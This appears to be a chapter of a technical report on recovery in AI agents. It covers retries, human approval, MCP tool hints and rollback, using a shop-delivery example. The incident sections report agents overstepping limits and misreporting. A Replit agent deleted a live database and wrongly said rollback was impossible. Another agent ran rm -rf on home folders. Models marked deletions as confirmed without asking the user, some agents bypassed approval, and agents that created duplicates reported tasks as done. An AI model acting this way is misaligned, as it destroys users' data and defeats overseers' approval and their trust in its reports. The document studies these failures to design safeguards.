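| 6. Email the customer | no | no, because the email went out | look for it in the sent folder before doing anything else |
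| 7. Book a courier | no | only after evidence that the first request ended without a booking | hold back any second booking |

The differences among steps 3, 4 and 5 matter if the shop restarts from step 1 or loses the checkpoint. It could then send the refund and the stock reservation again, but it would have to search the help desk for the ticket.

The harness also has to stop a resumed run from sending the email again by default. An empty sent folder isn't enough reason to resend if the folder updates slowly or the mail provider might still be processing the first message.

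At step 7, the agent may suggest a different courier company. A request to that company is a fork, but the harness should apply the same standard to it as to a retry, because the customer needs only one van.

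## Deciding which steps need a person

The harness is withholding a second courier booking because the first request may already have made one. It could wait longer, leave the booking alone or ask someone at the shop. Engineers disagree about how readily a run should stop to ask a person.

### What a person can find out

The best argument for asking a person is that they aren't limited to the courier company's software. An employee can phone the courier and have a dispatcher check the company's own queue and remove a request that hasn't gone through yet. The agent can't do this, even if it keeps checking the list of bookings.

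Trofimov and Novikov (2026) point out in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* that an unknown outcome stays unknown until the tool offers a way to resolve it. Until then, even a refund issued as a precaution is risky, because the original payment may never have happened.

A person can also take responsibility. A manager might accept the risk of a second van to keep a promise to a customer. The agent may also be the wrong one to repair its own mistakes. In *Remediation*, Vanlightly asks how an agent could know that it has lost track of the real state of the world. After reading a transcript of one that had, Vanlightly wasn't sure about letting such an agent even attempt a repair, in case it did more damage.

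*Chapter 10. Idempotency, Retries, Rate Limits, and Rollback Boundaries*, part of an online guide to building agents, treats an unknown side effect as a separate class of failure. If a request to open a help-desk ticket times out and a search doesn't show whether the ticket was created, the harness stops the run and escalates to an operator.

AWS's *AGENTREL07-BP02 Enable automatic recovery from agent execution failures* brings people in later. It sorts failures into those worth retrying and those not, and recommends a fallback or a person once the retries run out. It has no class for unknown outcomes, so a developer could easily treat a timeout as worth retrying. The shop might then send several courier requests before anyone heard of the problem. The guide also suggests substituting another tool when a call fails, which could send a request to a second courier company. AWS does recommend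 idempotency keys elsewhere, but this courier company ignores them.

Having a person review a step helps only if they bring something the agent lacks. A reviewer who saw the same empty list at 10:06 and clicked "approve" would also have ended up with two vans.

### Delay, cost and habit

People often object to asking for human approval because it causes delay. Microsoft's *Bulletproof agents with the durable task extension for Microsoft Agent Framework* (greenie-msft, 2025) advertises agents that can wait weeks for approval and cost nothing while idle. This addresses the computing cost, but the customer still has to wait and the warehouse still has to hold the item. The operator in LIMBO always answered correctly after 15 minutes, which a small shop can't promise at night.

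Agents are also taking more actions that might need approval. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi, 2026) cites Stein's analysis of 177,436 published tools. Tools that change something outside the agent rose from 27% to 65% of tool use between November 2024 and February 2026.

Frequent questions may also make the answers worthless. In *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts*, Metere (2026) argues that if the harness asks before every irreversible call, busy operators will approve everything. Metere proposes checking each skill, a package of instructions and scripts that extends an agent, before the run. The harness asks about every irreversible call made under an unverified skill. Once a trusted person has examined the skill and vouched for a list of actions, the harness asks only about irreversible calls outside that list. This moves much of the human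 work to a calmer time before the run, but it can't resolve a lost reply from the courier, since a well-tested skill can lose a reply too.

Metere, whose company develops software of this kind, gives no figures for how often operators approve by habit. *When Neither Side Confirms* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) surveys approval steps in agent software in detail, but it records whether a person gets to decide, not whether that person reads the request. The argument about habit is plausible, but neither paper tests it.

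### When asking is worth the cost

A simple rule shows how these considerations trade off. It is an illustration, not an established method. Let *p* be the probability that the first request took effect or still will. Let *D* be the harm of a duplicate, *O* the harm of an omission and *R* the cost of a review, including the delay. The expected costs are:

- retry: *pD*
- leave it alone: *(1 − p)O*
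- ask: *R*

The harness chooses the cheapest. For now, assume that the reviewer always finds out what happened and acts correctly.

Suppose a wasted courier trip costs the shop 12 dollars, a parcel that never ships costs 60, and a review costs 8. For a transfer of 50,000 dollars to a supplier, the shop might recover most of a duplicate payment, so *D* is 20,000 dollars. A missed payment costs 2,000 in penalties and delays, and a review, including a call to the bank, costs 50. These figures are invented.

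| *p* | Courier: retry | Courier: leave it | Cheapest (asking costs 8) | Transfer: retry | Transfer: leave it | Cheapest (asking costs 50) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.20 | 54.00 | retry | 2,000 | 1,800 | ask |
| 50% | 6.00 | 30.00 | retry | 10,000 | 1,000 | ask |
| 75% | 9.00 | 15.00 | ask | 15,000 | 500 | ask |
| 99% | 11.88 | 0.60 | leave it | 19,800 | 20 | leave it |

Asking is cheapest when

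*R/D < p < 1 − R/O*.

For the courier, that means between 67% and 87%. For the transfer, it's between 0.25% and 97.5%, so the harness should ask unless it is nearly certain what happened. If *R* is more than *DO/(D + O)*, no value of *p* satisfies the condition. That limit is 10 dollars for the courier and about 1,818 dollars for the transfer, so if the only person available for the courier charges 15 dollars for the interruption, the harness should never ask about it.

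The shop will rarely have a good estimate of *p*. This matters little for the transfer, where almost any estimate gives the same answer. For the courier, the answer depends on the estimate, but a wrong choice costs at most 60 dollars.

The rule also permits retries that Liu and colleagues would call unjustified, such as a second booking at 50%. It allows some duplicates because they are cheap. Someone at the shop should make that choice in advance and put it in the harness's settings, so that the agent doesn't make it halfway through a run.

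Now drop the assumption about the reviewer. If a share *h* of reviewers approve a retry without looking, asking costs

*R + hpD*.

For the transfer at 50%, this is 50 + 10,000*h*, while leaving the transfer alone costs 1,000. Asking is therefore better only if fewer than 9.5% of reviewers approve by habit. For the courier at 75%, the limit is about 11%. The limit is no higher for the large transfer than for the small courier booking because one careless approval can send another 50,000 dollars.

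### Which effects count as irreversible

Many designs use a simpler test and ask a person whenever an effect is irreversible. Metere defines an effect as reversible if the harness can restore the earlier state from a recent copy without outside help. Sending an email is irreversible by this definition, as is deleting a file from a store that the harness doesn't control. The same change to a file is reversible if the harness first holds it in a buffer, but irreversible if it goes straight to the disk. The harness can therefore classify a call by the route it takes, without analysing the tool's code.

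Partnership on AI, a non-profit organisation, lists payments, deletions and sent messages as irreversible, but counts actions through other companies' services as reversible where those companies allow reversal under some conditions. A courier booking that the shop can cancel is therefore reversible on this list but irreversible under Metere's definition, because cancelling it requires the courier's cooperation.

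If none of the skills had been verified, Metere's definition would require the harness to ask about the ticket, the refund, the email and the courier, interrupting someone four times over one lost parcel. Partnership on AI's list would require questions only about the refund and the email. The shop most needs to ask about the courier booking, because that is the step in doubt, but Partnership on AI's list omits it. Metere's definition includes it, but also requires questions about the ticket, which is harmless if unwanted, and the refund, which the payment service can recognise if repeated. Irreversibility is better used to set *D* in the cost rule than as a reason to ask in every case.

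### The labels on tools

Before it can apply any such rule, the harness needs to know what each tool does. The Model Context Protocol lets whoever builds a tool's server, the program that offers the tool to agents, attach four labels. The protocol calls them hints. The wording below follows a March 2026 post on the Model Context Protocol blog and the protocol's Model Context Protocol documentation for C# programmers:

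| Hint | Meaning if true | Assumed if nobody sets it |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only | the tool doesn't change its environment | false |
| Destructive | the tool may make destructive changes, as opposed to only adding things | true |
| Idempotent | repeating the call with the same details has no further effect | false |
| Open-world | the tool deals with outside parties | true |

The defaults are cautious. A harness that follows them treats an unlabelled tool as destructive and unsafe to repeat.

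The word "destructive" is misleading, though, because its opposite here is "additive", not "reversible". An email adds a message to an inbox, a courier request adds a booking, and a bank transfer arguably adds an entry to a ledger. The blog post advises developers to mark additive operations as not destructive, so a developer who follows this advice could give the email tool a label that makes it look safe.

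According to the post, the idempotent hint means in practice that a tool is "safe to retry on failure," but the hint covers only repeat calls with the same details, and a model may reword them when it retries. Trofimov and Novikov add that the hint doesn't supply an idempotency key. If a tool accepts one, its developer has to say so elsewhere in the tool's description.

The hints can also be false, because a developer can make a mistake or a malicious server can be labeled read-only and still delete files. When the idea first came up, Justin Spahr-Summers, a co-creator of the protocol, wondered "how a client makes use of this flag knowing that it's not trustable". The designers kept the hints but specified that software should trust them only from trusted servers. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) keeps that rule in the current specification. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world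 MCP Servers* (2026) gives similar advice about tool descriptions in general, recommending that application builders check tools first or allow only those on an approved list.

### How often the labels are missing or wrong

Many tools have no labels. Trofimov and Novikov queried every remote server in the protocol's official registry in July 2026 and collected 98,291 tools. Of these, 74.0% had at least one hint, but one publisher supplied 45.0% of the tools and labelled all of them. Among the rest, 52.8% had a hint. The destructive hint has no meaning on a read-only tool, and only 12.9% of all tools had a destructive hint that applied. Only 3.1% were labelled destructive.

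In *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, Afsar (2026) randomly sampled 400 servers that run on the user's own machine. The 195 that started offered 2,766 tools, 58.8% of which had no hints. Every server with tools provided hints for either all of them or none, so missing hints probably mean that the developer didn't use the feature, not that they were unsure about a particular tool. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) found hints on 325 of 1,856 tools in a smaller collection.

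These counts don't show whether the labels are true. Yao and colleagues came closer by comparing labels with code. They sampled 1,000 code repositories from the registry and picked 366 tools from those that a simple program had flagged as possibly destructive. Two language models from different companies read each tool's code, and a third settled their disagreements. The models judged 269 of the tools destructive. Two people then checked 60 of the tools and agreed with the models on 51 of the 56 they felt sure about. In the other five, the models had called a reversible or harmless action destructive.

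The researchers estimate that about 5.4% of the destructive tools were labeled as safe and had no server-side human confirmation. Including destructive tools that the program failed to flag raises the estimate to at least 10.6%.

Some of these labels are correct by the protocol's own standard. Yao and colleagues count sending messages and moving money as destructive, so they treat an email tool labelled "not destructive" as mislabelled even if its developer followed the blog post's advice. The shop has the same problem either way, because a harness that trusts the label will run the tool without a person's approval.

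### Whether the software asks at all

The specification recommends that a person always be able to refuse a tool call, but it doesn't define which program has to ask for approval. This could be the server or the *host*, the application that runs the model and forwards its calls. Yao and colleagues found that server and host developers often leave this to each other. The developers of one mapping server switched off its confirmations by default because they expected hosts to ask.

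An estimated 90% of destructive tools have no confirmation step on the server. Of 41 popular open-source hosts and developer kits, 32 have no approval step unless someone adds one. Seven request approval before ordinary calls, one uses the tool's hints to decide whether to request it, and one leaves that decision to a language model. In 39 of the 41, marking a tool as destructive changed nothing. Majeed and colleagues, as quoted by Yao and colleagues, found that 37.2% of the applications they studied have an approval step that blocks the call.

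Even when a server requests confirmation, the request may not reach a person, because it has to go through the host. The researchers found 168 tools that request confirmation by default before a destructive action. If the host can't pass the request on, 38 of them block the action and 30 carry it out. The other 100 accept a confirmation setting that the model can fill in itself, so a person may never be asked. In 135 of 160 test runs where a user had asked for a note to be deleted, the model marked the deletion as confirmed on its first call without consulting the user.

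Hosts could close most of this gap by asking for approval before running any tool that isn't labelled safe. Across the 25 applications in the sample, destructive tools would then run without approval in 5.4% of application-tool combinations, down from 60.7%. But for tools that the program had flagged and the models then judged not destructive, hosts would ask in 82.6% of combinations, up from 32.5%. If Metere is right about habit, many of those extra questions would make the important ones less useful.

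A team with a few dozen tools can keep its own list instead of relying on strangers' labels. *Chapter 10* suggests recording for each tool whether it is safe to repeat, whether it needs a key, how many retries to allow, whether anyone can reverse the action, and what to do if the outcome is unknown. Its entry for email allows no automatic retries and only manual reversal, and requires the harness to check what happened before doing anything else. The team could add *D*, *O* and *R* to its list.

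### What the reviewer needs to see

The specification recommends showing the user a tool's inputs before the call goes out. This is enough for approving a first attempt, but a reviewer who is deciding about a repeat also needs the history. For the courier booking, the request might contain:

| Part of the request | Contents |
|---|---|
| Exact action | book one collection for order 5512, from the warehouse to the customer's address, tomorrow morning, for 12 dollars |
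| Reason for stopping | the first request timed out at 10:00, and the courier ignores keys |
| Receipts | the refund number, the stock reservation and the sent email, but no booking number |
| Checks so far | the list of bookings was empty at 10:02 and 10:05, which doesn't rule out a late booking |
| Steps that depend on it | sending the tracking number and closing the ticket |
| Promise already made | the customer has an email announcing a replacement |

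The receipts should come from the services' own records, not from the agent's account of the run. The line about late bookings is just as important, because without it the reviewer may misread an empty list as the agent did.

"Approve or deny" is also a poor question here because the shop needs to know whether the first booking exists, and a reviewer can approve a second one without finding out. The harness could instead ask the reviewer to phone the courier and then either enter the booking number, which is hard to do out of habit, or confirm that the courier has cancelled the first request.

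### One approval for one action

An approval should cover one exact request, because an agent can change the contents afterwards. Metere describes an operator who approves adding one line to a log, after which the agent writes a different line to the same file. The paper's audit would miss this change, because it compares the harness's log with what changed in the outside world only by the type of action and its target. In the delivery run, an approved email to the customer could go out with a different delivery date and still pass the audit.

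The harness should therefore send exactly the request that the reviewer saw, and ask for a new approval if the agent changes the address, the price or the date. The approval should expire after one use. Otherwise, permission for the first courier booking would also cover the second, as it would if the reviewer had clicked the "always allow" button that some applications offer.

The audit can still find problems that were missed earlier. In Metere's scheme, the request, decision and result share an identifier, and the harness records a failed network call as an error. If the courier had accepted the booking anyway, later comparing the log with the courier's records would reveal a booking with no logged success. In 27,000 simulated runs, this comparison caught every mismatch of the four kinds Metere injected and raised no false alarms. A program approved every request, so the runs didn't test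 how well human reviewers perform, only the bookkeeping.

### When nobody answers

Metere recommends treating silence as a refusal after a time limit. Codex CLI, a coding agent from OpenAI, already behaves this way when no user is present. In tests by Yao and colleagues, it refused to delete a note because nobody could approve it. The developers of a server for Kubernetes, a system for managing software across many machines, chose the opposite default. Their server lets an action proceed if the host can't request confirmation.

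Refusal is the better default for a second courier booking because it can't create a duplicate. But if the first request never went through, the customer is still waiting for a parcel, and the shop bears the full cost *O*. The harness should keep the case open, mark the outcome as unknown, and pass the question to another person after a set time.

Refusing everywhere would also make agents much less useful. Yao and colleagues estimate that 71.0% of the combinations in their 25 applications would end in a refusal if every destructive tool without its own way of reaching a person refused whenever the host couldn't pass on its question. Some of those refusals would come after the user had already given approval in the host, because the server can't detect that approval. The researchers suggest letting a host declare that it obtains human approval, so that servers would need to refuse only when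 no one had been asked.

A late approval may also be out of date. When a manager approves the second booking on Monday morning, the first van may already have come, or the customer may have cancelled. The harness should recheck the courier's records before acting on the approval, and ask the manager again if anything they saw has changed.

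## What recovery has achieved in real use

Most of the results so far come from simulations and prototypes. To find out how recovery works for people who depend on agents, *Exercised, Rarely Recovered* (Hapuarachchi, 2026) searched the public record on 50 systems and found 128 reports of someone using a recovery mechanism in a real run. The run recovered fully in 19 of these reports, partly in 54 and not at all in 45. The outcome was unclear in the other 10.

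### How Hapuarachchi graded the systems

Of the 50 systems, 26 are coding agents (such as Gemini CLI and Aider), 12 are open-source systems for running long-lived agents (such as n8n), and 12 are research systems (such as Atomix and RAC).

Hapuarachchi set the grading rules before starting the search. Each system received a grade for each of eight recovery mechanisms, based on the strongest public evidence: nothing found, documented, demonstrated, measured in a test, or used in a real run. The top grade required a report by an identifiable person about a particular run. Feature requests and general remarks about using the undo button didn't count.

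AI agents did most of the grading. Two agents, one running on Claude Opus 5.5 and the other on GPT-6 Astra, worked without access to each other's grades and agreed in 298 of 400 cases. Where they disagreed, another agent decided without knowing which model had given which grade. Hapuarachchi then checked every final grade and outcome against the evidence, but no other person checked them independently.

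The outcomes are less certain than they appear from the counts. For 35 items, the two agents agreed that someone had used the mechanism but disagreed about how the run turned out. Whether a run counts as a partial recovery or a failure is often a matter of judgement.

### Resuming, undoing and reading the log

The table covers the 38 systems that people use outside research:

| Mechanism | Systems that at least document it | Reports of real use | Full recoveries |
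|---|---|---|---|
| Resume from a checkpoint | 37 | 27 | 1 |
| Logs detailed enough to use for recovery | 38 | 25 | 7 |
| Human approval or interruption | 37 | 22 | 7 |
| Rollback of the agent's own work | 34 | 15 | 1 |
| Retries, sandboxes and validation checks | 37 or 38 each | 39 in total | 3 in total |
| Compensation for outside effects | 2, in a limited form | 0 | 0 |

Resuming from a checkpoint has a poor record. Besides the one full recovery, there were 13 partial recoveries and 13 failures. Some users could resume only after deleting leftover lock files by hand, and others got their session back without its settings. Both problems arose in restoring the agent's own state, which should be easier than recovering from side effects on outside services.

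None of the 25 reports about logs described an outright failure. In the successful cases, a saved transcript let the user work out what had gone wrong and repair it. This supports keeping detailed records, but it isn't a fair comparison of logs and checkpoints. A log does nothing by itself, so it has fewer ways to fail than a program that tries to restart a run, and the person reading the log did much of the recovery.

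Human approval led to full recovery in 7 cases and failed in 9. Some users interrupted an agent stuck in a loop. In other cases, the agent bypassed the approval step, or a user approved a destructive action.

None of the eight categories covers idempotency keys or read-backs, so these reports can't confirm or contradict the simulations in which those remedies did well. Most of the products are coding tools, which mainly change files. For a shop whose agent issues refunds, the table is therefore evidence about checkpoints and undo buttons, not about payments.

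### Why 19 out of 128 is not a success rate

For 98 of the 128 reports, the only evidence from the software's users is issues on GitHub, the site where many projects host their code and track bugs. People open issues there when something breaks, but rarely to report that a session resumed normally.

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a tool tries to resume 10,000 sessions in a month and 9,990 continue without trouble. If three of the ten users whose sessions fail open an issue, and nobody writes about the sessions that worked, the public record contains three failures and no successes, even though 99.9% of the sessions resumed correctly. The public record is therefore weak evidence of how often recovery works.

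The counting method adds to the problem. Each of the 128 reports is one combination of a system and a mechanism, with one outcome, so a popular tool's checkpoints count once however many people use them. Comparisons between mechanisms are also affected, because someone who reports a bug may well mention that the log helped to find it, whereas someone whose undo worked has nothing to report.

The makers could calculate real rates from their own records, such as the share of resumed sessions that finished the task, but Hapuarachchi found that they seldom publish any measurements of recovery. Until they do, the reports are useful mainly for locating faults. A developer choosing what to test first has good reason to start with resume and rollback, since users rely on both and report problems with them.

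### Research systems that nobody is known to operate

None of the systems that hold effects back or compensate for them has this kind of field evidence yet. Across the 12 research systems, Hapuarachchi counted 56 stated guarantees about recovery, 12 of them with a formal definition or proof. No public report describes any of these guarantees working in a real run. Eleven of the 12 systems have been tested only on benchmarks. The exception, AgentScope, is a general framework for building agents, and the evidence of its use comes from its vendor.

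This is partly because the work is new. Atomix dates from 2026, and companies have good reason to wait before using a research prototype to handle payments. Two of the systems have no public code. Still, the benchmark results for Atomix and Cordon come from simulated shops and deliberately chosen risks.

The gap between research and products is widest for compensation. Six research systems at least document it, and three have measured it. Among the 38 products, only Langflow and Letta have anything similar, and both only clean up their own records when a later step fails. No product lets a developer declare that "cancel booking" reverses "book courier" and then runs the cancellation when a task fails. A shop that wanted this for the delivery run would have to build it. The products instead try to prevent harmful effects through approval and sandboxes, or to restore local files.

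Hapuarachchi is also a developer of RAC, which performs this kind of compensation, and so has an interest in finding that products lack it. The paper discloses this and grades RAC using only public sources. The finding is easy to check because a single product with working compensation would disprove it.

Research on long-lived agents has a similar imbalance. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) classifies 435 works on agents that keep information between sessions. Most of the attention went to storing and retrieving information, with less on governing, recovering or deleting it. The paper calls rollback "the rarest capability".

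### An approval that covered too much

Human decisions can go wrong, as in one of Hapuarachchi's cases. A user asked Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent, to set up a new project. A software package got stuck while installing, and the user clicked "allow always". The agent then ran *rm -rf*, which deletes folders and everything in them, on the user's home folders.

The approval step worked as designed, but the permission the user gave while looking at a stuck installation also covered a deletion that had not yet been proposed. If the permission had covered only one exact command, the deletion would have required separate approval, which even a hurried user might have refused.

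### A database that could be restored after all

In July 2025, a coding agent made by Replit deleted the live database of Jason Lemkin, a software entrepreneur. According to Fortune (2025), the agent initially told him that a rollback would not work. In posts that LatestLY reproduced, Lemkin wrote that the agent also said all versions of the database had been destroyed.

Lemkin tried the rollback anyway and later posted that "Replit was wrong, and the rollback did work." Fortune describes the recovery as manual, so it is unclear how much work it took. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. He said the company had backups and offered a "one-click restore" of the whole project. The Stack, a technology news site, criticised Lemkin for accepting the agent's word.

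After deleting the data, the agent made a second mistake, this time about recovery, when it classed the deletion as irreversible. If Lemkin had believed it, the data would have stayed lost even though a usable backup existed. An agent's statement about what can be undone needs to be checked against the service's own records, just like its statement that a courier is booked. Replit could check whether a deletion is reversible from its list of backups, without using a model.

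Masad announced several changes, including separate databases for development and live use, a better rollback system and a planning-only mode for the agent. Separating the databases does the most to prevent a repeat, because an agent without access to the live data can't delete it.

According to Replit's *Checkpoints and Rollbacks*, a rollback currently restores a database only if the user selects that option, and then only the development database. Restoring the live database takes a separate procedure. After an accident like Lemkin's, a user who relied on the ordinary rollback would get the old code back, but the live database would stay as the agent had left it.

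### Undo that goes too far, or not far enough

An undo command has to separate the agent's changes from everyone else's. In another of Hapuarachchi's cases, an Aider user ran the undo command on a bad edit and also lost their own work, which they had not saved to Git. Aider's *Git integration* describes how the tool guards against this by saving the user's pending changes to Git as a separate version before it edits a file. That protects work done before the agent's edit, but not anything the user adds to the file afterwards.

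A Kilo Code user had the opposite problem. Reverting undid the main agent's edits but not those of its sub-agents, the helper agents it had started. This left the project with half of a change in place.

Users of other tools describe files disappearing. In the thread *Bug Report* on Google's developer forum, a user of its Antigravity coding tool reports returning to an earlier point in a conversation with the tool and finding files deleted, though Git still had copies. A reply in *Critical Data Loss Bug*, on the code editor Cursor's forum, confirms a known fault in which undo deletes files instead of reverting them. The suggested workaround was to save everything to Git before using undo.

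An agent can also cause the loss by attempting a repair. In *Cursor agent just delete my changes by "git restore" in sandbox*, a Cursor user reports that the agent ran a standard Git recovery command, which returns a file to the last version saved in Git. The file contained several new bibliography entries that the user had never saved to Git, so the command permanently deleted them.

These are individual accounts, so they don't show how common such losses are. In them, the work survived when a separate system held a copy. The Antigravity user recovered the files from Git, and Lemkin's data was recovered from Replit's backups. A shop's equivalent is the payment company's list of refunds or the courier's list of bookings, which rolling back the agent cannot alter.

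All of these incidents happened in software development. The framework issues collected for ACRFence include repeated charges and emails, which indicate that duplicates also occur in outside services, but these are harder to notice than a missing folder. In Li's simulations, agents that created a duplicate usually reported the task as completed. A company that finds a second refund in its accounts also has little reason to publish it. The shortage of detailed public cases is therefore weak evidence that such failures are rare.

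### What a rewind restores in current tools

The makers are fairly open about the limits in their documentation. Anthropic's guide to Claude Code states that its checkpoints cover only file changes, and that actions on databases, outside services and deployments can't be checkpointed. Google's *Rewind sessions for agents* states that developers using the company's Agent Development Kit are responsible for restoring any outside system. Google's *Rewind* describes the equivalent feature in Gemini CLI, and Cursor has a short page on its checkpoints.

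| Tool | What a rewind can restore | What it leaves as it is |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | the conversation, and files the agent changed with its editing tools | changes made by shell commands, most sub-agent edits, most manual edits, linked files, all remote systems |
| Cursor | files the agent changed | manual edits |
| Gemini CLI | the conversation, and files the agent changed with its editing tools | manual edits, changes made through the shell |
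| Agent Development Kit | the state and stored files of one session | information shared between sessions, all outside systems |

Cursor's button is also missing from cloud agent sessions. According to a reply in the forum thread *Restore Checkpoint not an option*, this is deliberate, because the changes happen in a remote environment rather than on the user's machine.

The exclusion of shell commands matters because agents constantly use these typed instructions to the operating system to move files, install packages and run programs. A rewind can restore the old version of a file that Claude Code changed with its editing tool, but it generally can't restore a file that Claude Code deleted with *rm*. The user may not know whether the agent used the editing tool or a shell command.

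Gemini CLI has a second command, */restore*, which Google says returns all of a project's files to an earlier snapshot. That is broader than a rewind, but it wouldn't recover deleted home folders outside the project. Hermes Agent, made by the AI company Nous Research, covers more of the dangerous cases by taking a snapshot before certain commands run. Nous Research's list of these commands includes *rm*, *git reset*, *git clean* and *git checkout*, but not *git restore*, which erased the bibliography entries.

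Recovery that covers more changes can also erase work the user wants to keep. In May 2026, GitHub documented a rewind feature for its Copilot command-line agent that restored the entire workspace to an earlier snapshot. The rewind reversed the effects of shell commands, but it also reversed the user's manual edits and deleted any file created since the snapshot. Users could not undo it.

By September, GitHub described a narrower version that restores only the files Copilot changed. If a file no longer matches what Copilot last wrote, the tool assumes the user has edited it since and skips it. Compensations in a saga also leave later changes in place. The drawback is that Copilot's mistakes stay in any file the user has since edited. The September page also still warned that a rewind restores the whole workspace, so readers could not tell whether their own edits were at risk.

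### When the agent forgets what it did

Most of these tools can rewind the conversation as well as the files. This is sensible when the agent has only changed files, because its memory then matches the project. If the agent has also sent an email, rewinding makes a duplicate more likely, as with AgentRewind, because it removes the email from the model's conversation history but not from the customer's inbox.

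Claude Code and Gemini CLI let the user restore files and keep the conversation. This is the better choice if the agent has contacted an outside service, for example by sending an email, because the conversation history still includes that action. However, the history no longer matches the files, and Google advises Gemini CLI users that they may need to tell the model the files have changed. In Anthropic's kit for building agents, rewinding files never changes the conversation, so Anthropic leaves any such explanation to the developer.

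Google's Agent Development Kit keeps rewound requests in its log for debugging and audits but doesn't send them to the model. A developer could use that log to protect the delivery run. Before a rewound agent continues, the harness would search those requests for calls that change something outside the agent and give the agent a list of them. The list would show one email sent to the customer and one courier request with an unknown outcome.
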